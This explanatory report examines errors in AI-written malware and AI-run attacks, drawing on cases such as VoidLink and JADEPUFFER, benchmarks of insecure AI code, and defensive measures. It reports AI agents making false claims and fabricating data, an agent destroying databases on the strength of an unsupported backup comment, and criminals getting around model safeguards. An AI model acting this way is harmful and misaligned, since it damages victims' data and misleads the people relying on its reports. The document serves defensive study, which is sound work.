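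The malware's developer left a directory on a server open to anyone. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes its contents, which included source code, test reports and a detailed work plan covering as much as 30 weeks for three teams named Core, Arsenal and Backend. The earliest planning document was dated 27 November 2025, but a test report from 4 December recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines. These dates did not fit the plan, which at face value confirmed that a well-funded organisation was responsible.

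Check Point Research concluded that a model, probably directed by one person, had written the plan and nearly all of the code. The three teams existed only in the plan. To test this, the researchers gave the recovered documents to a model in the same coding software, TRAE, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, and it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. The test shows that a model could have written VoidLink from those documents, but the dates and the close match between the code and the written coding standards are better evidence that one did.

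The formula Vouvoutsis and colleagues used to estimate programming effort gives about 264 person-months for 88,000 lines, or 22 years of work for one person. An analyst who inferred staff and budget from the program's size would have been wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation.

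Neither of Check Point Research's reports mentions a serious bug in VoidLink, but they are about how the developer built it, so the malware could still have flaws defenders could use. The plan called for tests and acceptance criteria at each stage, which suggests the developer caught many of the errors APT36 missed.

The mistake that exposed VoidLink's developer was unrelated to the quality of the code, but using AI made the consequences worse. TRAE automatically saves files that preserve parts of the user's instructions to the model, and the developer seems to have copied these to the server along with the source code. Models also tend to write thorough documentation, and much of VoidLink's included dates. Without AI, a person working alone and in a hurry would probably have left much less for investigators to read.

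### Security flaws in ordinary AI-written code

These four cases are too few to show how often models make errors. Researchers have measured this for ordinary software and found that much of the code that runs is not secure.

In 2025, Veracode, which sells tools for finding software flaws, tested more than 100 models on 80 programming tasks. The models produced insecure code in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). A year later the figure was 44%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), although nearly all of the code was free of syntax errors. The best model in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote secure code 68% of the time. The previous year's best model did so 72% of the time, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026). Veracode tested the models without a coding agent's tools and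 did not ask them for secure code.

Agents with tools do not do much better when nobody mentions security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 450 tasks, three for each of 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task gave an agent a project with the affected code removed and asked it to write that code again from a description of what it should do. The three tasks differed in how much code was removed, from a single function to a large part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack still succeeded against it.

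The six agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1%. Wu and colleagues then repeated the tasks with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code. Three improved by 15 to 22 percentage points and the fourth by only about one. All four still failed most of the tasks. The agents did best with memory errors, which a programmer can prevent with a check in the code itself. Their code almost never withheld data that a program should not reveal, because that depends on a policy they had not been given.

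One model in the test, GLM-5.3, tended to write security checks that the program never called. The Windows version of VECT similarly contains code for detecting analysis tools that it never uses, although nobody has shown that a model wrote VECT.

Wu and colleagues chose projects where a human had already made a serious error, and they favoured difficult ones, so their 25.1% figure does not show how often AI-written code is secure in general. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a study of 7,703 GitHub files that their developers attributed to AI tools. Automatic checkers found a weakness in 12.1% of the files, and Python had the highest rate of any language. The 12.1% figure is probably too low, because such checkers miss many flaws.

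Errors in AI-generated code are most dangerous for people who can't judge the code. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for simple automation scripts of the kind non-experts request, and found exploitable flaws in every one. They used another AI tool, Claude Code, to look for the flaws, so some may be false alarms. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. FunkSec's members and the British ransomware seller may have had the same misplaced confidence, but no one has asked them how secure they thought their code was.

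### Misused cryptography

Most of these tests concern websites, databases and memory. Ransomware depends on cryptography, where the evidence is more mixed and the latest models do better on some of the tasks that matter most.

In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) had two models write 23,760 Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as encrypting data, storing a key or generating random numbers, under varied instructions. They discarded programs that did not compile or did not use the required library, then looked for 13 known kinds of misuse with an automatic checker and by hand. With no added guidance, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs contained at least one misuse, compared with 58.5% for Llama 3.3, a much older model. An earlier study by Mousavi and colleagues found misuse in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs for the same tasks.

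Error rates differed widely between tasks. GPT-5.5 made no detected error when generating random numbers, the step that DarkBit's and Rhysida's programmers got wrong, but it often made errors when storing keys and when deriving them from passwords. Llama 3.3 misused the library in every valid program for symmetric encryption, the kind that ransomware uses on files. A malware author's choice of model could therefore greatly affect how many such errors the malware contains.

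Lu and colleagues gave each model one attempt, with no chance to run or correct the program, and they turned off GPT-5.5's extended reasoning. A current agent would probably make fewer errors. A general instruction to write secure code reduced GPT-5.5's rate of misuse by 18.9 percentage points, but Llama's by only 5.2. However, a program with none of the 13 kinds of misuse may still have other flaws.

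A smaller study examined code more like FunkSec's program, which was written in Rust and used ChaCha20-Poly1305, a cipher that also detects changes to the data. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) collected 240 Rust programs that used either this cipher or a form of AES. Only 56 (23.3%) compiled. That is far below Veracode's near-perfect syntax scores, but the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and often called functions that the cryptographic library does not have. They also had no compiler feedback to help them fix errors.

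Elsayed and colleagues found a problem in 32 of the 56 programs, or 57%. All 32 handled errors in a way that could crash the program but would not expose any data. Only two had a critical flaw. One contained a built-in key, and the other used the same nonce twice. The rate that matters for recovering encrypted files is therefore about 4%, though a sample of 56 is too small for a precise estimate. CodeQL, a widely used automatic checker, missed both critical flaws and raised two false alarms, so an author who relied on a general checker like it would have learned nothing useful about the encryption.

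Researchers are also trying to get models to make fewer of these errors. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of five models as they wrote code increased the share of code that used cryptographic libraries securely by 5 to 15 percentage points. If AI companies adopt such methods to protect ordinary software, malware authors who use the same models will benefit too.

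### How far the measurements apply to malware

A security flaw in malware is a mistake only if a defender can use it. The measurements apply most directly to criminals' web panels, which are ordinary web applications. If models write more of these panels and nobody asks for secure code, defenders should keep finding flaws like the one in StealC's panel.

AI's effect on encryption errors is harder to predict. An accidental wiper does not fully work, because it cannot restore the files it encrypts. The agents in Wu and colleagues' tests usually produced working code when given a clear description of what it should do. But breakable ransomware already does everything its author would normally test. AI assistance might therefore reduce the errors that destroy files more than the errors that let victims recover them for free. That would be fairly good for victims, but the prediction is inferred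 from tests on ordinary software. It also assumes that the author describes the whole task to the model and tests the result, which APT36 often seems not to have done.

GPT-5.5, however, made no mistakes with random numbers. Predictable keys have made several of the best-known free recoveries possible, so if most ransomware authors used a model that good, there could be fewer decryptors of this kind, even if errors in storing keys continued.

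Much malware also starts from somebody else's code, and agents tend to copy the faults they find there. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each pair repeated the same task, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. On average, agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. The effect was only about 3.4 points in a separate test, where agents added a new web application to a project that already contained unrelated insecure ones.

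When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They could recognise most of the flaws but had still followed the example in front of them. An agent that extends leaked ransomware code could likewise copy its errors, just as the people who borrowed from the Mydoom worm copied a mistake in it. The agent might find the errors if its user asked for a review, but repairing a flaw is harder than noticing it. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on identifying and repairing vulnerabilities in 353 tasks, and the second-best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, fully succeeded in about 25% of them.

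Malware authors also work under conditions that none of these studies reproduce. AI companies ban them, so they may use weaker models, and they can't openly ask other programmers to review their code. They also differ widely in how much they know about the errors that ruined earlier ransomware. The studies are therefore better evidence of which errors are likely to persist than of how common those errors will be in malware.

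### AI-written malware that nobody recognises

Check Point Research ended its account of VoidLink by asking how many other sophisticated programs people had built with AI without leaving evidence of it. That possibility seriously weakens conclusions drawn from cases like FunkSec and APT36, where analysts recognised the use of AI from odd comments, emoji and leftover files. A developer careless enough to leave these signs is probably also careless about bugs, so the known cases would have more bugs than AI-assisted malware as a whole.

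Known cases could greatly overstate how often AI-assisted malware has serious errors. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 AI-assisted programs have a serious error, and that analysts recognise AI's role in 18 of those 30 but in only 7 of the other 70. Then 18 of the 25 known cases, or 72%, have a serious error, although the true rate is 30%.

VoidLink supports the objection, because analysts missed AI's role until they found the developer's files. Check Point Research's digest adds that capable developers leave fewer traces in criminal forums, where researchers mostly see people asking a model for malware as though they were using a search engine. It recommends that analysts assume AI was involved even without signs of it. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help measure AI's effect, because an analyst who assumes that every program is AI-assisted has no unassisted programs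 for comparison.

Analysts can also make the opposite error by blaming AI for bad code without good evidence. Some reports linked the faults in VECT and Sicarii to AI, although nobody has shown that a model introduced either one. If people assume that broken malware is probably AI-written and working malware is probably human-written, AI's record will look poor whatever its real effect.

Both problems concern who or what wrote the code. For defenders, it matters more how often new malware has a flaw they can use, and they can look for flaws without knowing where the code came from. Comparing this rate before and after coding assistants became common would avoid the need to recognise AI-written code, although it would still miss programs that nobody detects.

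AI companies' records offer another way around the problem. Anthropic identified the British seller from the seller's use of Claude, so the malware did not have to fail, or even reach a victim, for the case to become known. Each company's records cover only the misuse it catches among its own users, but they are less likely to leave out AI-assisted malware simply because it worked.

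## Mistakes in attacks planned or run by AI

VoidLink's developer used a model to write malware in advance. In an AI-run attack, a model also carries out the intrusion, choosing commands, reading the results and adjusting. Its errors take effect on a live system, often before a person sees them, but it can correct some within seconds.

In late June 2026 an AI agent broke into an online server, moved on to an organisation's database, encrypted records there and left a ransom note. The cloud security company Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the attack as the first documented case of a language model running an extortion operation from start to finish.

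### A key that nobody kept

The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a free tool for building AI applications, and sent more than 600 separate programs in a short time. On the database server, it encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. Its code displayed the encryption key once but did not save it or send it anywhere. The victim could not have recovered the records by paying a ransom, so the agent had accidentally destroyed them.

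The agent also deleted whole databases, which no key could have restored. According to a comment in its code, the data was already backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. If the comment was false, the agent destroyed data that the operator could have sold or held for ransom.

The ransom note may have contained another mistake. Its bitcoin address is a standard example in developers' documentation, so it is very common in the text that models learn from. If the agent reproduced it from memory, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, with every deposit moved out immediately, and the operator could own it. Clark can't tell which explanation is right, because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions or settings.

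The same agent was very good at correcting errors that caused a visible failure. It created an administrator account, tried to log in and failed. Thirty-one seconds later it sent a 15-line program that replaced the account, and after another 11 seconds it was logged in. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to find the cause and write the correction. The lost key caused no visible failure at the time, because the encryption itself worked. The problem would have appeared only when a victim paid and asked for the data back.

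### The second campaign

JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server in July with a new program called ENCFORGE. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, compares the two campaigns. These are the main differences relevant to the earlier mistakes:

| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Scripts that the agent wrote during the attack | A finished program, prepared beforehand |
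| Key | Displayed once and lost | Locked with a public key, so the holder of the private key can recover it |
| Target | Records on one database server | About 180 types of file, many of them used to store or train AI models |
| Payment | To the bitcoin address in the note | Instructions by email |
| Contact | An email address | The same email address |
| Evidence of data theft | Only the comment about a backup | None |

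News coverage made ENCFORGE sound more destructive than it is. The headline of Mascellino's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (2026) would suit the June attack better, and Clark's own title also describes ransomware built to destroy AI models. A victim without backups might lose a model that would cost $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild, by Clark's estimate. But the operator keeps the keys, and so should be able to restore the model for a victim who pays. Nobody has published a test of this, and Ryuk's faulty decryptor shows that files can be damaged even when the attacker has the keys.

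The agent also made at least one apparent error in July. It tried to download ENCFORGE from JADEPUFFER's own control server, but the file did not arrive. Clark says the server did not recognise the name the agent requested, which probably explains the failure. Instead of correcting the name, the agent spent more than five minutes writing scripts to move the file to another part of the machine, each fixing a fault in the last. Clark presents this as a sign of how well the agent adapts. But if the file never arrived, the scripts had nothing to move, and Clark does not report that ENCFORGE encrypted any files.

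### Who corrected the lost key

In the July campaign, the agent no longer had to write the encryption code, so the campaign does not show that it had become better at handling keys. Clark thinks the change is consistent with "an operator investing in reusable infrastructure between campaigns". The operator may have written ENCFORGE, bought it or had a model write it, and may already have had it in June, since Sysdig knows only when it first saw the program. Sysdig's first report, which explained that the key was lost, came out before JADEPUFFER returned, so the operator could have learned of the mistake there. As with VECT, keeping the mistake secret would not have preserved any way to recover the data.

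It is fairly clear that one operator ran both campaigns, which used the same email address and came from the same network address. Someone else could have copied the email address from Sysdig's first report, but victims who wrote to it would then have reached the original operator.

A person did some of the work in June. Clark said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a human had set up the servers, chosen the victim and pointed the agent at it. The agent also logged in to the database with a password that it had not found on the victim's systems, so somebody had probably obtained it in an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* uses these details to correct coverage that said the attack had no human oversight.

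Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, judged the operator to be unskilled for two reasons (quoted in Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). The operator let a model encrypt a system without making sure the keys were stored, and did not provide their own bitcoin address. The first is a good reason, because an extortionist has little to sell without the key. For the second, Walton assumes that the model made up the address, which Sysdig could not establish.

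Walton made these comments by 6 July, two weeks before Sysdig described ENCFORGE. ENCFORGE doesn't prove Walton wrong, since an unskilled person can buy a good tool or ask a model for one. But anyone who used the June mistake to predict the operator's next move would have been wrong within three weeks. Walton also objected that many reports used the name JADEPUFFER for the agent instead of the operator, which makes it easy to forget that a person is responsible.

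Sysdig watched both campaigns only from the Langflow server. It captured the programs that the agent sent there, including those aimed at the database, but it could not see the operator's computer. The server contained planted text that the agent read and acted on, so it was probably a decoy, although Clark does not call it one. If it was a decoy, the July campaign has no known victim.

### False claims of success

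The unsupported comment about a backup resembles an error that Anthropic reported the year before. In September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

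Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The spies therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's false claims may not have been a large obstacle. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. Even if false claims doubled the review time, Claude would still have done most of the work. Anthropic does not say how many of the claims were false, or whether any organisation escaped because of one.

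A false claim matters more when nothing exposes it. A false claim that a password works is exposed as soon as somebody tries the password, but JADEPUFFER's agent could delete the databases without finding out whether a backup existed.

A model's factual errors sometimes hardly slow an attack. In September 2026 an affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware-for-hire operation, broke into a group of British schools. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's analysis for Bitdefender, describes commands that addressed the schools' backup software in a way that did not match its maker's documentation. Baciu considers this typical of writing from memory instead of from the manual. People also misremember manuals, so the error alone is weak evidence of AI. Despite the error, the attacker copied 40 financial files, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them, according to Coker's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid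 Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026).

### Plans left on a public server

A Russian-speaking intruder whom Amazon investigated in early 2026 relied on AI to plan attacks and write tools. Between 11 January and 18 February, this person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic entering and leaving a network. Their management pages were open to the internet and their passwords were weak, so the intruder did not need to exploit a flaw in them. There were fewer victims than firewalls because some organisations had several.

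*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon Web Services, rates the intruder's skill as low to medium. The AI services supplied detailed plans with time estimates, expected success rates and technically accurate instructions, but the intruder struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. The intruder's notes record repeated failures, often because the owners had already updated the software, and describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected". Cybersecurity Dive treats this difficulty in adapting as further evidence that the intruder was a novice.

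The victims' precautions, not attacker mistakes, caused most of these failures. The FortiGate intruder usually gave up on a difficult target and moved to an easier one, which was sensible with hundreds to choose from. JADEPUFFER's agent instead read each failure itself and tried something else, whereas the FortiGate intruder had to understand the problem well enough to ask for help with it.

The intruder's clearest mistake was keeping the whole operation on a server that anyone could reach. Amazon's investigators found the AI-written plans there, along with victims' firewall settings, login details and the tools' source code, all unencrypted. As with VoidLink, the amount of code would normally have suggested a well-resourced team, but the exposed files showed otherwise.

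At least once, the intruder also gave an AI service a full description of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to get further. A request like that leaves evidence with the company that runs the service. Anthropic could describe the Chinese campaign in such detail because the spies had run it through Anthropic's service.

AI-run attacks create many such files because the files help the attack. In the Chinese campaign, Claude kept notes on the systems it had found, the passwords it had stolen and the tasks that remained. The notes let the group resume after an interruption and hand work from one operator to another.

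### Comments, labels and regular timing

JADEPUFFER's programs were full of plain-language comments explaining what the agent was doing and why, including which databases it expected to give the best return. People rarely write explanations for a command they will use once. The FortiGate intruder's tools had comments that only restated function names, and the 3AM attacker's scripts had numbered revisions and labelled their output. Analysts treated all of this as evidence that a model had written the code.

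Baciu found further evidence in the 3AM attacker's timing. On 13 September the attacker repeated a failed command after 41 seconds, changed one part of it 49 seconds later, and sent a complete rewrite 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small change. The delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds over nine retries, whatever the size of the change, but moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu concludes that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries. Bitdefender expects attacks divided this way to become more common in 2027 because they make economic sense.

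Nine retries are a small sample. Bitdefender also could not examine the attacker's computer, so it does not know which model was involved or whether a person was copying text between the model and the schools' network. Delays of 40 seconds or more fit copying fairly well. By contrast, the Chinese campaign made several requests a second at its busiest.

These signs helped analysts reconstruct the attacks, but none of the accounts reports that they stopped one. They also didn't help victims recover their files, as a guessable encryption key would have. Clark suggests that defenders could use an agent's comments to detect an attack and work out its purpose, but the comments are not always reliable. An investigator who believed the comment about a backup would have told the victim that its databases still existed somewhere, and might have spent days looking for evidence of theft.

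### Which errors better models might remove

False claims will probably hinder attackers less over time. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that the Chinese group's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Some attackers had built checks into their operations. One Russian-speaking criminal had the agents' findings retested before they went into a report, and a Chinese-speaking group told its agents to require evidence for the software flaws they reported.

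The results suggest that false claims were no longer a serious obstacle. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A single activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, whereas the Chinese group had succeeded against a handful of its roughly 30 targets. The activist's targets may have been easier, so the comparison does not measure how much the models improved. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, which leaves out operations that false claims may have ruined.

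It is harder to predict what will happen to mistakes like the lost key. A more capable model might realise, without being told, that an extortionist needs to keep the key. JADEPUFFER provides no evidence of this, because the finished program took over that part of the job.

Explanatory comments in code have little to do with a model's ability. Models write them because ordinary users find them helpful, and a better model may write more of them. The comments could still disappear if attackers decide they are a risk. Anthropic reports that people who run influence campaigns already ask Claude to remove signs of automated writing from their articles, but it does not describe intruders doing the same with their code.

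Better models could make timing more revealing, because a model that writes a correction in five seconds is even harder to mistake for a person. Attackers have a reason to accept that risk, since speed is much of what they gain from an agent. One break-in described in Anthropic's September report went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Leftover planning files will probably become more common as agents work for longer and need more notes. Whether outsiders can read them depends mostly on how careful the operator is. Anthropic describes mixed operational security among several affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate ran an automated system that had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords and other secrets, but they exposed their own server's address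 and several of their own access tokens.

People still choose the targets, review the stolen data and decide how to make money from it, and they can make mistakes in this work that a better model would not prevent.

The known cases provide little evidence about the errors that the most capable models make. Anthropic found no intrusions that used its Fable or Mythos models, whose safeguards greatly limit their use in attacks. Amazon and Sysdig do not identify the models in their cases, and Bitdefender could not. The 3AM affiliate was making errors from memory in September 2026, but it may have been using a model that was already well out of date.

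## What happens to defence if attackers err less

Suppose that AI tools halve the share of ransomware attacks in which the program has a flaw defenders can use. In the earlier formula for victims spared, that share was 10%, and mistakes spared ten victims in every 1,000 attacks. At 5%, they spare five. If the number of attacks then doubles to 2,000, mistakes again spare ten victims, but attackers have hit twice as many organisations.

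The table keeps the other invented values from that example. Defenders find half the flaws and reach 40% of the affected victims in time, and half of all victims have no usable backups.

| Case | Attacks | Attacks with a usable flaw | Victims spared | Victims with neither backups nor a decryptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 490 |
| Half the share of flaws | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 495 |
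| Half the share of flaws, twice the attacks | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 990 |
| As above, but the extra 1,000 attacks come from newcomers with flaws in 20% | 2,000 | 250 | 25 | 975 |

Halving the flaws adds five people to the last column, while doubling the attacks adds 495. The gap narrows but doesn't close if mistakes matter more than the example assumes. With the most generous values tried earlier, mistakes spared 80 victims in 1,000. Halving the flaws would then mean 40 victims lose their free recovery, while doubling the attacks would still add 460 people to the last column.

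In the last row, there are two and a half times as many flawed attacks as at the start, even though established groups have become more careful. Researchers could release more free decryptors than before while the number of victims without one nearly doubled. An influx of new attackers is plausible. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged it highly likely that AI tools would give more people access to intrusion capabilities (*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*). If many newcomers relied on the same model or the same leaked code, they might also share a flaw, and discovering it could help victims of several groups.

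The formula counts only attacks that get as far as encrypting files. If AI fixes a crash like the one that stopped the Akira affiliate, the formula therefore counts one more attack, and the share of flaws does not change. Coding agents correct visible failures like this most easily, so AI could increase the number of successful attacks even if no new attackers appeared.

### Which benefits would shrink first

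Free decryptors that rely on predictable keys look most at risk, given GPT-5.5's results with random numbers. Decryptors built from keys that police have seized would be unaffected, and existing tools would still work for people who kept their old encrypted files.

Gangs would probably also fix published flaws sooner. DarkSide took only a day, so AI could hardly have helped it, but Mallox may have left its flaw unfixed for 15 months. AI would make the most difference to groups like Mallox, whose programmers are slow or don't know they have a problem. It could also undermine secret help for victims if gangs routinely used it to look for flaws in their own code. In the earlier example, secret help would rescue six victims instead of 18 if the gang found and fixed the flaw by itself after three months.

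Taking over control servers should remain possible for longer, because a criminal whose web panel works has little reason to ask a model for more secure code. Police can also seize a server with the hosting company's help, even if its software has no flaws.

AI would remove some of the mistakes that help analysts identify attackers, but not others. A model would not have misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". The person who searched for English phrases on a GRU-managed server could now ask a model to check the draft, though this would leave a record with an AI company unless the model ran on the GRU's own machines. But no coding tool would have stopped Park Jin Hyok's colleagues from mixing their office accounts with their secret ones for years, and nobody can take back a nickname used on a public forum in 2004. Analysts would also learn less about an attacker's skill from clean code, as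 in the example with invented error rates.

### Defences that work against careful attackers

Most of what protects organisations has never depended on attackers making mistakes. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications, exploiting remote services, sending deceptive messages or misusing valid accounts. Installing updates promptly closes many of the openings in applications and remote services. Strong authentication helps against deceptive messages and account misuse, particularly passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key that a fake login page cannot capture.

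The FortiGate intruder's notes are good evidence that updates work, because they record attacks that failed where the owners had already installed updates. NCSC (2024) reports that businesses with the basic controls required by Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme, were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. The controls probably do not explain the whole difference, since a company that gets certified is likely to be careful in other ways too.

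Keeping software updated is becoming more work. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November 2026 that developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the core (kernel) of the Linux operating system in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI is helping to find such vulnerabilities. Each fix protects the organisations that install it, but also gives attackers a hint about how to attack those that don't. The NCSC now wants organisations to update internet-facing systems within hours.

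Backups work even when the ransomware's encryption has no flaws. If 66% of victims had usable backups, the share that relied on them in Sophos's survey, the figure in the last column of the table's third case would fall from 990 to about 673. That is a far larger improvement than decryptors provide in any of the four cases. Organisations have to keep their backups out of an intruder's reach. The 3AM affiliate who attacked British schools sent commands to the schools' backup software. Organisations also have to test their backups, or they may learn only after an attack that the backups are incomplete. Neither precaution helps if the attacker threatens to publish stolen files.

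Behavioural detection can catch malware that nobody has seen before because it looks for suspicious actions, such as one program rewriting thousands of files in a few minutes. So far, attacks run with AI have been easy to notice. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC describes the software criminals use to direct AI agents as noisy, because it searches so exhaustively. But noise is partly an attacker mistake, and the agency warns that future tools may be quieter. An extortionist who searches a network more discreetly still has to copy files, encrypt them or both.

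It is harder to tell how much payment tracing, infiltration and arrests depend on attackers' mistakes. Bitcoin keeps a public record of every transfer, so investigators can follow a ransom even if the gang is careful. In June 2021 the US Justice Department traced Colonial Pipeline's payment and seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, then worth about $2.3 million. But the FBI needed the private key to the gang's wallet to take the money, and it has not explained how it got the key. It has also said little about how it entered Hive's network. Police announced three arrests in the KillSec case in 2026, but many earlier arrests began with a mistake. If attackers became more careful, police would have to rely more on informers, undercover officers and company records. These methods can work against competent criminals, but they are slow and favour large targets.

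### AI for taking malware apart

Defenders have the same models as attackers, and these could greatly speed up malware analysis. Reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does, can take an expert hours or days.

In 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, an AI system that does this by itself. It receives a file with no background information, examines it with standard analysis tools and decides whether it is malicious. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, the system links each claim in its report to something it found in the file, so that a person can check the claim. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said the system had several times contradicted a human expert and been right (Help Net Security's *Project Ire*).

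Project Ire's precision is the share of the files it calls malicious that really are, and its recall is the share of all malicious files that it catches. On public collections of Windows drivers, programs that let the operating system control hardware, it achieved a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83, according to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*. In a second test, on nearly 4,000 files that other automated tools had failed to classify, precision fell only to 0.89 but recall dropped to 0.26, as TechRepublic's *Project Ire* reports. If 1,000 of those files had been malicious, the system would have caught 260, missed 740 and wrongly flagged about 32 harmless ones. That is still useful, because a person would otherwise have had to examine all of the files.

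These figures are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Newer research suggests both what they can do and why the scores need care:

- Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested nine leading models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. For one of the two sets, models could produce some answers from the puzzle's description alone, which means they had memorised them. Most solutions still held up when the researchers changed superficial details, so the models were also doing real analysis.
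- *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) describes using a model to build a stand-in control server that malware will talk to, so that analysts can watch it respond. It also cites an earlier experiment by Fujii and Yamagishi, in which a model explained what malware did with up to 90.9% accuracy.
- *LCC-LLM* (2026) warns that general-purpose models can make claims about malware that nothing in the code supports. An analyst who believed such a claim might look for a key that doesn't exist.

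Stand-in servers could make it easier to search for bugs with the method Caballero and colleagues used in 2010. The number of possible paths through a program can grow too large for that method to follow. A language model avoids that problem by guessing what the code means from its patterns, but its guesses need checking.

Deciding that a file is malicious is a different task from finding a weakness in its encryption, and there is no good published measure of how well AI finds such weaknesses. Results from ordinary software are encouraging. DROMOS, a British government project planned as a four-week trial of AI on the government's own networks, found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. But the government controlled the systems it was examining, whereas a defender analysing malware has to start with somebody else's compiled program.

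#### Could better analysis make up for fewer flaws?

AI could make up for a moderate fall in the share of flawed attacks by helping defenders find more of the flaws. If that share halved and defenders found every flaw instead of half of them, they would still spare ten victims. Once defenders were finding every flaw, any further fall would reduce the number of victims spared.

Attackers can also search for flaws before defenders do, and they have the source code. Suppose every ransomware author had an agent review the code, the agent caught about 70% of the flaws, as in Sun and colleagues' test, and the author fixed all of those. The share of attacks with a usable flaw would fall from 10% to about 3%, and defenders who found every remaining flaw would spare six victims. These assumptions are pessimistic for defenders, since many authors won't ask for a review and agents often fail to repair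 the flaws they find. Defenders also have more time, because they can examine an old program again with each new model.

Reaching more victims would help as much as finding more flaws. In that pessimistic case, raising the share of victims reached from 40% to 67% would bring the total back to ten. Most of Hive's victims had not reported the attack, so this share could rise a lot, mainly by more victims calling the police.

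### What model developers can do

AI companies can train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, monitor accounts for misuse, and leave material about attacks out of the training data. Refusals and monitoring work best when the model runs on the company's own computers. Anthropic could ban the British ransomware seller because the seller was using its service. Criminals get around these safeguards by using open models, whose weights anyone can download, or by buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The NCSC blames both for making AI-assisted attacks cheap.

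Even recent models have sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

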